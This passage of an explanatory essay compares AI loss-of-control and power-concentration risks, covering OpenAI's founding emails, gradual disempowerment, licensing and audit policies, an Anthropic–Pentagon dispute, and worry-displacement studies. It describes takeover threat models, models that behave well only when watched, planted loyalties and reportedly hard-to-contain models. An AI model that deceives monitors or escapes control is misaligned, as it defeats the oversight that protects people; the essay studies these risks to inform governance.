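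The 23% also depends on the assumptions that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both are true would put the risk from these routes at about 11.5%, and someone who thinks the chance is 5% would put it at about 1%.

The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher estimate, putting the probability of stable autocracy as the default outcome at more than 50%. The two figures describe different outcomes, since an autocracy can have far more than 25 people in charge. The post's concern is that AI will displace workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond. In its simulation, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. Its author expects parts of the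 post to be wrong.

### Why some researchers reject the question

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has warned about misaligned superintelligence for longer than most of today's AI companies have existed. If MIRI is right, a human dictator is very unlikely to control such a system. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares co-wrote, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. It states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

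If they are right, the developer's character and politics make no difference, because a tyrant and a democratic government that built the same machine would both lose control of it. A dispute over who should own it would be harmful, because it would suggest that somebody could win. The forum post *We're all in this together* says that almost everything depends on which engineering problem people solve first, building a superintelligence or building an aligned one. It describes the developers as confused rather than evil.

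Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument in his essay *Control Inversion*. He expects increasingly autonomous AI to absorb power rather than give it to its users as tools do, which would make a race to superintelligence "ultimately self-defeating" (quoted in *Import AI 435*).

Another objection to talk about who controls AI is practical: it can encourage developers to race. A developer who believes that someone will build superintelligence soon, that whoever builds it will rule, and that the current leader in the race is untrustworthy has a strong reason to get there first, even if that means being less cautious. The more the developer fears its rival, the stronger this reason becomes, but that fear doesn't make superintelligence any easier to control. If superintelligence turns out to be controllable, winning the race prevents a rival's tyranny. If it doesn't,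 the developer has brought forward a disaster for everyone and left less time to prevent it.

### How fear of a Google "dictatorship" helped to start OpenAI

In 2015, DeepMind, which Google owned and Demis Hassabis led, was the laboratory that most worried others in the field. On 25 May Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", according to the forum post *OpenAI email archives*.

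OpenAI launched that December. On the same day, according to Markowitz's *Will AI save us or destroy us?*, Yudkowsky "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive". Musk still feared DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

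The founders soon came to distrust one another. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, they realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and they began to plan a for-profit company. The Decoder reported that, by OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, initially control the board and be chief executive.

Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, objected in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he himself feared Hassabis might create one. They wrote that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk called the email "the final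 straw" and told them either to leave and start something of their own or to keep OpenAI a non-profit. Altman became chief executive.

The fear persisted after the quarrel. Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk, wrote to him that she would not press him further about Hassabis but had needed to raise the subject once because it had been "plaguing" her, according to court records in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

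To someone who shares MIRI's view, OpenAI's founders spent years fighting over who would control a technology that nobody can control, and added a major competitor to the race in the process. The emails support the claim about adding a competitor fairly well. They do not show that fear of Google was the decisive motive, since the founders also wanted influence for themselves, and they cannot show how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI.

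### Replies from those who worry about human power

Warnings about misalignment also contributed to the same race. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman has credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk that two of those founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety. If helping to start a race counts against a warning, it counts against warnings about both misalignment and power concentration.

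The 2017 quarrel also shows that asking who will control AI can restrain people. Brockman and Sutskever resisted Musk's terms because they had considered what he could do with the company if it succeeded. Governments and companies will also compete for control of AI whether or not safety researchers discuss it. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War "a warning shot" for the power struggles to come, and it concerned systems far short of superintelligence.

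The two sides also disagree about how bad a human takeover would be. 80,000 Hours argues that people willing to seize power may be unusually malevolent, and that even well-meaning rulers would have no reason to keep serving others once their position was secure. It cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI systems could also enforce a dictator's values permanently, even after the dictator died. A human takeover could therefore be as bad as an AI takeover. It could even be worse, because a vengeful ruler might keep people alive to suffer, whereas a misaligned system might kill them because they were in its way.

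80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power might do less harm than feared, since AI could create enough wealth for powerless people to live well and a perfectly secure ruler would have less reason to repress anyone. It doesn't find these arguments particularly compelling. Even a kind ruler would narrow the range of possible futures. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems shape what happens, which leaves less room for bargains between people with different moral aims. Still, someone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone would consider a dictator who leaves most people alive less of a disaster.

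Some researchers doubt that the distinction between human and AI takeovers matters. In her forum post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports two complaints she has heard. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so observers at the time could not tell which kind they were watching. The second is that humanity would lose most of the value of the future whoever ended up in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that disempowerment could also be gradual, in which case there may be no takeover to classify.

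### Will there be a period of powerful but obedient AI?

Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be a period when AI is capable enough to replace soldiers, officials and workers but still does what its owners want, and how long that period would last. An AI-enabled coup would need such a period. If it lasts for years, human power grabs are a separate danger from loss of control and deserve their own safeguards. If it lasts for weeks or never comes, a would-be dictator has little or no time to use AI before losing control of it.

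The field is divided partly because people disagree about how suddenly AI will improve. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open*, an essay about OpenAI's original approach, says that slow progress would probably produce many roughly equal systems, which people could adjust until they cooperated. The essay accepts that the main worry would then be who controls them. But Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in ability that would leave no time for adjustment, and the essay expects something closer to that. Bensinger and colleagues cite the game of Go as a precedent, because within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

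A board game is a poor guide to running an army or a ministry. Cotra observes that several companies are advancing within months of one another, which so far looks more like the gradual case, though she also thinks automated AI research could end this pattern. Reports from November 2026 of unreleased models that their developers struggle to contain suggest that AI may already be becoming less obedient, but developers may still learn to fix such failures before AI can replace an army.

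The figure from nonplus can be used to estimate roughly how confident someone must be in alignment to think human takeover is more likely than an AI disaster. If superintelligence arrives this century and failed alignment always leads to disaster, the chance of a human takeover is 0.23 × *a* and the chance of an AI disaster is 1 − *a*, where *a* is the chance that developers succeed at alignment. The two are equal when *a* is about 81%. If failed alignment leads to disaster only half the time, the threshold falls to about 68%. People at MIRI put the chance of success far below both thresholds. Someone whose estimate is below both could still choose to work on human power grabs because so few others do.

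An attempted human takeover could lead to an AI takeover, but this calculation treats the two as alternatives. A leader who wrongly believes an AI is loyal could use it to attempt a coup and hand power to the AI instead. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who want power may be less willing to use AI to seize it if they think it might turn on them. Warnings about loss of control could therefore also deter some human power grabs, if the people tempted to attempt them believe the warnings.

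## Do the remedies for one danger make the other worse?

Loss of control and concentration of power can have the same cause. An AI company might, for example, use its strongest models internally before anyone outside knows they exist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two scenarios that could follow if nobody governs such use. In one, the models secretly pursue their own goals and people lose control of them. In the other, the company's privileged access gives it power that outsiders neither notice nor restrain.

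One danger can also bring about the other. A small group that answers to nobody can take risks with a system it barely understands. Conversely, a government frightened by AI failures could give control of the technology to a few groups it trusts.

Reducing one danger can make the other worse. Better alignment would help people keep control of AI, but it would also make AI more useful to a tyrant. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that this trade-off depends on social conditions rather than being inherent in the technology. If governments slowed the most dangerous kinds of development, for instance, regulators would have more time to prepare for both misuse and misalignment.

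### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control of their future without a coup or an AI takeover, through what they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, they observe, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems cannot run without human labour, taxes and cooperation. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century.

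If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people at nearly every kind of work, a firm that insists on human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that insists on human officials and soldiers will fall behind its rivals. As people become less necessary, they lose their leverage over employers and governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens because they need less tax from them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits could be in the same position.

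Markets and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one area also spread to others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let it replace more. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence events. The economy could keep growing while land and energy became too expensive for them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

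Gradual disempowerment fits neither framing neatly. Each AI system may do exactly what its operator asks, and no person or group may end up with the power that everyone else has lost. Company owners would probably gain at first, but competition would push them to delegate their decisions to AI too. Owning capital may not protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position.

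The argument also poses a problem for campaigners against inequality. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. This reduces poverty and the companies' share of wealth, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people have protected themselves from the economy by relying more on the state. More direct democracy has a similar drawback, because it would leave the state more exposed to whoever or whatever shapes public opinion.

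Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may own and decide, and taxes on the revenue it generates. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, since countries and firms that accept them would lose ground to those that refuse. The most doubtful step in their argument may be the claim that voters would fail to use their power while they still had it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies' growing influence over politics and culture would weaken resistance. This prediction is based on incentives and can't be tested against history, because every past economy has needed people.

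### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, that destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

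Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

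This story is largely made up of the present harms and inequality that opponents of corporate power emphasise, so they could use it to call their concerns existential without mentioning superintelligence. It ends in collapse, whereas under gradual disempowerment the economy may run smoothly without people. One objection is that humanity has recovered from earlier collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies are far more tightly connected, as the covid-19 pandemic showed. But connections also help societies recover, and Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration, without estimating its probability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both accounts also assume AI keeps improving without interruption.

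Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risk requires centralised control, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, while accumulative risk requires many bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches. But people who fear entrenched power will be wary of centralised control, even if it might help prevent a sudden takeover.

### Objections to central control

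This wariness now exists within AI safety too. Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Her *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner finds a preference for stasis in several popular safety ideas, including the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and ideally only one. Her most extreme example is an essay by Nick Bostrom, which concludes that protection against inventions that would destroy civilisation by default would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Toner objects that people drawn to such solutions pay too little attention to the harm those solutions would do if no such invention exists.

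Jeremy Howard, whom Toner cites, goes further. He takes AI's potential power seriously but considers centralised power a greater risk than misaligned superintelligence. Toner also recommends defensive accelerationism, which means deliberately developing technologies that protect people against other technologies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the idea, partly as an alternative to central control.

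Toner expects AI safety researchers to reply that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead or disempowered. She agrees, and counts AI takeover among the threats to a dynamic future. But she thinks preventing it by "massively concentrating power" would also be a failure. Avoiding both is a reasonable goal, though it leaves open what to do if only central control can prevent a takeover. Toner says she doesn't really have solutions.

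### What each policy does to both dangers

The table below gives the likely effect of nine policies on each risk. The entries rest mostly on reasoning, because few of these policies have applied to advanced AI long enough for anyone to measure the results.

| Policy | Risk of losing control | Risk of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of frontier training | Lower, if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model and refuse it | Higher if only rich companies can comply; possibly lower if the rules bind the largest companies and courts can review decisions |
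| Single national or international project | Unclear: it ends the race among its members but may intensify the race with outsiders | Higher: no comparable project remains to check it |
| Secrecy about models | Mixed: thieves and reckless users get less, but outsiders can't spot failures | Higher: insiders alone know about the strongest systems and can use them |
| Open weights | Higher for dangerous models, because nobody can recall the copies; lower for weaker ones that outsiders can study | Lower, though owners of large data centres can still run far more copies |
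| Antitrust | Mixed: developers depend less on one company, but more of them may race | Lower among companies; little effect on governments |
| Public computing capacity | Lower if researchers use it to test models; higher if it adds a competitor to the race | Lower if an independent body allocates it; higher if the government rewards its allies |
| Independent audits | Lower, if auditors can detect misbehaviour that a model hides | Lower, if auditors also look for secret loyalties and can publish what they find |
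| Whistleblower protection | Lower: staff can report failed tests and ignored warnings | Lower while companies still need staff who could expose a plot |
| Halt to superintelligence | Lower, if nobody continues in secret | Mixed: nobody gains a superintelligent workforce, but enforcement needs a powerful agency |

Supporters of a single AGI project hope that it would end the race between companies and simplify oversight. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an essay from Forethought, questions whether it would end the race. China might try to slow a centralised American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A US government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because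 it would concentrate power. Supporters can answer that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that AI takeover may be likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

An international project to build AGI would divide control among governments, although they would still depend on the people who run it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that if AI then improved very fast, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the world. That project would decide for itself whether to give power back to others.

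Open weights avoid this dependence because anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run and modify it without permission. But the developer cannot take back the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Toner supports open models but wants some precaution before a developer releases the most advanced ones. For instance, outside researchers could test a model before its developer publishes the weights.

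Antitrust law weakens the largest companies directly. But if a regulator split one leading laboratory into three, each might have more reason to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Strict antitrust law could also stop companies from agreeing to slow down together, unless legislators made an exception. A public computing centre raises a similar problem because a government could use it either to check private models or to build a rival one.

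Audits and whistleblower protection are more likely to reduce both dangers, because they expose what a company is doing without giving its models to anyone else. Auditors can use some of the same methods to find goals that a model acquired by accident and loyalties that someone planted. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) combines central oversight with decentralised development. It suggests independent bodies with the legal power to demand evidence, alongside competing public, private and open-source models.

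A halt to superintelligence would need more central power than an audit. In Anthony Aguirre's proposal Keep the Future Human, verification systems built into hardware would report how much computation it performs to an international agency. Member governments would agree on limits with the agency and give them legal force. The agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that seemed safe. Officials with such authority could favour some countries over others, and existing companies would keep whatever lead they had. Still, the power to limit computing is much narrower than the power superintelligence might give its owner. The greater danger may be that someone cheats, because a secret project would have no competitors while everyone else obeyed the halt.

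### Licensing in detail

Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a very capable model. Toner recalls that for months in 2023, people in AI policy who focused on existential risk treated licensing as a standard recommendation. Two workshops she helped organise that August concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least at that time.

Suppose that security, outside testing and paperwork cost $30 million per model, whatever the model's size. That adds 1% for a company that spends $3 billion on training, but 50% for a start-up that spends $60 million, and investors may not be willing to cover it. If approval also takes six months and the start-up's running costs are $5 million a month, the start-up spends another $30 million before it can sell anything, while the large company can support itself with income from its existing products.

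The regulator could exempt every model that costs less than $500 million to train. The start-up then pays nothing, and the rule applies only to the companies that already have the most power. But a small company loses the exemption once it grows enough to train a more expensive model. Cheaper models will also become dangerous as training methods improve, and if the regulator lowers the threshold to cover them, the start-up will come back under the rule.

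Another option is to charge developers in proportion to what they spend on training. If the regulator did the compliance work itself, the two models would cost it $60 million. A levy of 2% on training budgets would raise $60 million from the large company and $1.2 million from the start-up, enough to cover both. The start-up's charge would fall from 50% of its training budget to 2%. The large company would pay twice as much as under the flat charge, so it would have a reason to lobby for the flat charge.

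A regulator's discretion is harder to deal with than cost. A regulator that can refuse a licence can also reward a government's friends and punish its critics, and a head of state who controlled the regulator could choose which companies build the strongest AI. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would limit this, as would officials whom the head of state cannot dismiss at will. The licence would also have to cover models a company uses only internally. Otherwise the company could escape the rules by never releasing its best model, which would make both dangers worse.

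Licensing could reduce both dangers if it included these safeguards. Otherwise, it would probably provide some protection against reckless development by entrenching the companies that already lead. In either case, the regulator needs tests that can distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when watched. Without such tests, developers would bear the costs of licensing while the public gained little safety.

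### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) disputed who may set limits on a powerful model. In autumn 2025 the department had asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its model Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

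The two bans correspond fairly closely to the two framings. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. This is a worry about state power. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI is not reliable enough to run them, which is closer to a worry about control. He added that such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show, which would also matter to someone who fears soldiers that never refuse an order.

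On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic still refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk.

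Two courts then reached different conclusions about separate labels under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It also noted that Anthropic's bans were purely contractual, since the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version.

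The government's case drew on doubts about whether anyone can control AI. At the hearing, one judge in the majority had called the model unpredictable and the other had called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The training that helps a developer keep a model safe also lets the developer influence what the model refuses to do, and the majority treated that influence as a risk to the state. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

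In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Supporters of the government see the company as the one with too much power. The America First Policy Institute backed the department in court and objects to a "private veto over lawful operations". It wants officials accountable to the American people to set the terms of war. This is a strong argument against relying on a company's conscience, since nobody elected Amodei and another chief executive could use the same influence for worse ends. But the department's standard was whether a use was lawful, and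 Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law had not caught up with AI. Congress could write the limits into law, which would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.

The dispute also complicates the case for having several suppliers. Multiple suppliers protect a government from secret loyalties in one company's AI, but they also let the government replace a company whose limits it dislikes. A single national project would weaken such limits further, because no independent company would be left to refuse.

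## Does hearing about one danger lower concern about the other?

A person can worry about two dangers even when their remedies conflict. But people who say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms often assume that each person has a limited amount of concern. Psychologists proposed this idea long before anyone applied it to AI, and the covid-19 pandemic gave them a good opportunity to test it.

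### The finite pool of worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when one threat worries them more, other threats worry them less. The psychologist Elke Weber first used the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the early evidence. Among Argentine farmers, more concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. In Britain and the United States, concern about climate change seemed to fall during the recession that began in 2008. But a recession also changes what newspapers print and what politicians promise, so a fall in concern has several possible causes.

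The pandemic suddenly gave people a large new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, how serious they thought climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose covid. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020.

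So people were talking about the climate much less but worrying about it roughly as much. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about covid rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The paper concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

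*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early version of the study, found that when covid took up more of the news and of Twitter, climate change and terrorism took up less, but the economy and unemployment took up more. Two AI dangers that people see as connected might also gain attention together. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic visibly put people out of work, whereas the link between rogue AI and concentrated power is much harder to see.

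If covid had displaced worry about the climate, that worry should have fallen most among the people most afraid of infection. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) tested this in Norway in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*. Climate worry fell slightly among 7,998 people between January 2020 and January 2021, but in the subsample who also answered questions about infection, the fall was unrelated to how much they feared it. Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that fear of covid was associated with more worry about the climate across 28 European countries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek found something similar in Ukraine in autumn 2023. Of the people who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those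 it had affected least.

Most of these studies compare people or dates, so they can't fully separate cause from coincidence. A randomised experiment can, and *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) cites one in which young Americans' concern for the environment did not fall after they learned the true toll of the pandemic in their state. The paper also suggests that worries may form a hierarchy, with a new threat displacing other concerns before environmental ones. A study that follows only two worries could miss this.

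Some evidence does support the hypothesis. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. As covid cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and with less fear and anger, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a later analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, found the same pattern, strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years. A loss of attention alone would not explain why the remaining tweets were calmer. But the people who kept tweeting about the climate may have differed from those who stopped, whereas the British and Norwegian researchers questioned the same people twice.

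Hearing about another danger may lower support for policies more easily than it lowers worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned covid or Russian military aggression than when it mentioned only the climate. Gregersen and colleagues describe an American experiment in which people tended to support policies on whichever threat they were focusing on at the time, covid or climate change.

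### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) compared two kinds of warning about the same technology, whereas the pandemic studies compared two separate hazards. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

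Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about its immediate dangers to society, and another only about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across the groups.

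Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, the only question was about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately whether an outcome would occur within ten years and how significant it would be if it did. They used all three measures in Study 3.

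The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
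| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from that harm. Participants in Study 3 still thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were much more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

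The one exception is in Study 2, where the existential-risk headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, but this was the largest change in any of the ten-point ratings, and missing the cut-off so narrowly is a poor reason to ignore it. A better reason for doubt is that the fall did not recur in Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its three ten-point ratings of immediate harms. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The fall in Study 2 could have been chance, or it could depend on one of those differences.

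### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi tested present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, but not concentration of power. Someone could read about rogue AI and stay just as worried about deepfakes while thinking less about who owns the systems. Such stories could also change whom people blame. If a story presents the machine as the villain, readers may see the company that built it as another victim. Ratings of capability, likelihood and impact would not measure this change.

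Participants gave their ratings only right after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the extra concern about catastrophe lasted until the next day, or what months of repeated coverage would do. Because the control group read nothing, Hoes and Gilardi also could not separate the effect of existential-risk headlines from the effect of reading about AI at all. If any alarming story about AI raises every rating a little, that rise could hide a small amount of crowding out.

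Hoes and Gilardi also report no test of whether headlines about immediate risks lowered concern about catastrophe, although one group in the experiments read such headlines. The effect could differ in this direction, because critics of AI companies often add that talk of extinction is marketing. A reader who believes this has a reason to worry less about extinction, even if they are able to worry about both dangers. A warning about corporate power without that claim might not have the same effect.

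*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, counts the experiments as evidence that hearing about one danger does not distract individuals from the other. It leaves open whether funders and regulators are distracted.

### Do people who fear one danger also fear the other?

A survey for the website Clearer Thinking covered both concentration of power and loss of control. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *Study Report*). Misinformation ranked first. The concerns closest to the two framings ranked as follows.

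| Concern | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|
| AI used for authoritarian control | 3 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |
| Ceding more and more control to AI | 7 |
| Inequality | 11 |
| Superintelligence | 13 |

Many neighbouring ranks below the top three are too close to separate statistically. The wording also mixes the two framings. About half the participants read a longer description of each concern, and the description of superintelligence included the idea that a person who controlled such a system might control the entire world.

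People who worried about one of the 16 concerns tended to worry about the others. The correlations between pairs of concerns were all positive and averaged 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. If everyone had the same fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers, some of the correlations would have to be negative, because more worry about one danger would leave less for the rest.

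This fits the idea that the two dangers are complements, meaning that worry about one increases worry about the other. It doesn't prove that idea, because some people worry more about everything, as Gregersen and colleagues note in their discussion of covid and the climate, and some choose high numbers whatever the question.

Two worries can be positively correlated even when one crowds out the other. Suppose an anxious person rates their worry about loss of control and about concentration of power at 3 each, while a calm person rates both at 1. Both then read a warning that raises their worry about loss of control by one point and lowers their worry about concentration of power by one point. The anxious person's ratings are now 4 and 2, and the calm person's are 2 and 0. The anxious person still scores higher on both, so the two worries remain positively correlated.

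Following the same people over time gives better evidence because it controls for lasting differences in how anxious they are. Sisco and colleagues did this during the pandemic and found that people whose worry about covid increased also became more worried about climate change. A run of bad news could still have raised both worries, but general anxiety probably isn't the whole explanation. In a separate survey of 5,059 Americans, reported in the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, each extra point of worry about covid was associated with about half a point more worry about the climate but less than a tenth of a point more about immigration.

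In a small experiment within the Clearer Thinking survey, participants who read longer descriptions with examples were on average only 0.14 points more concerned than those who read one-sentence definitions, a difference that chance could explain. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Most participants may also have already made up their minds.

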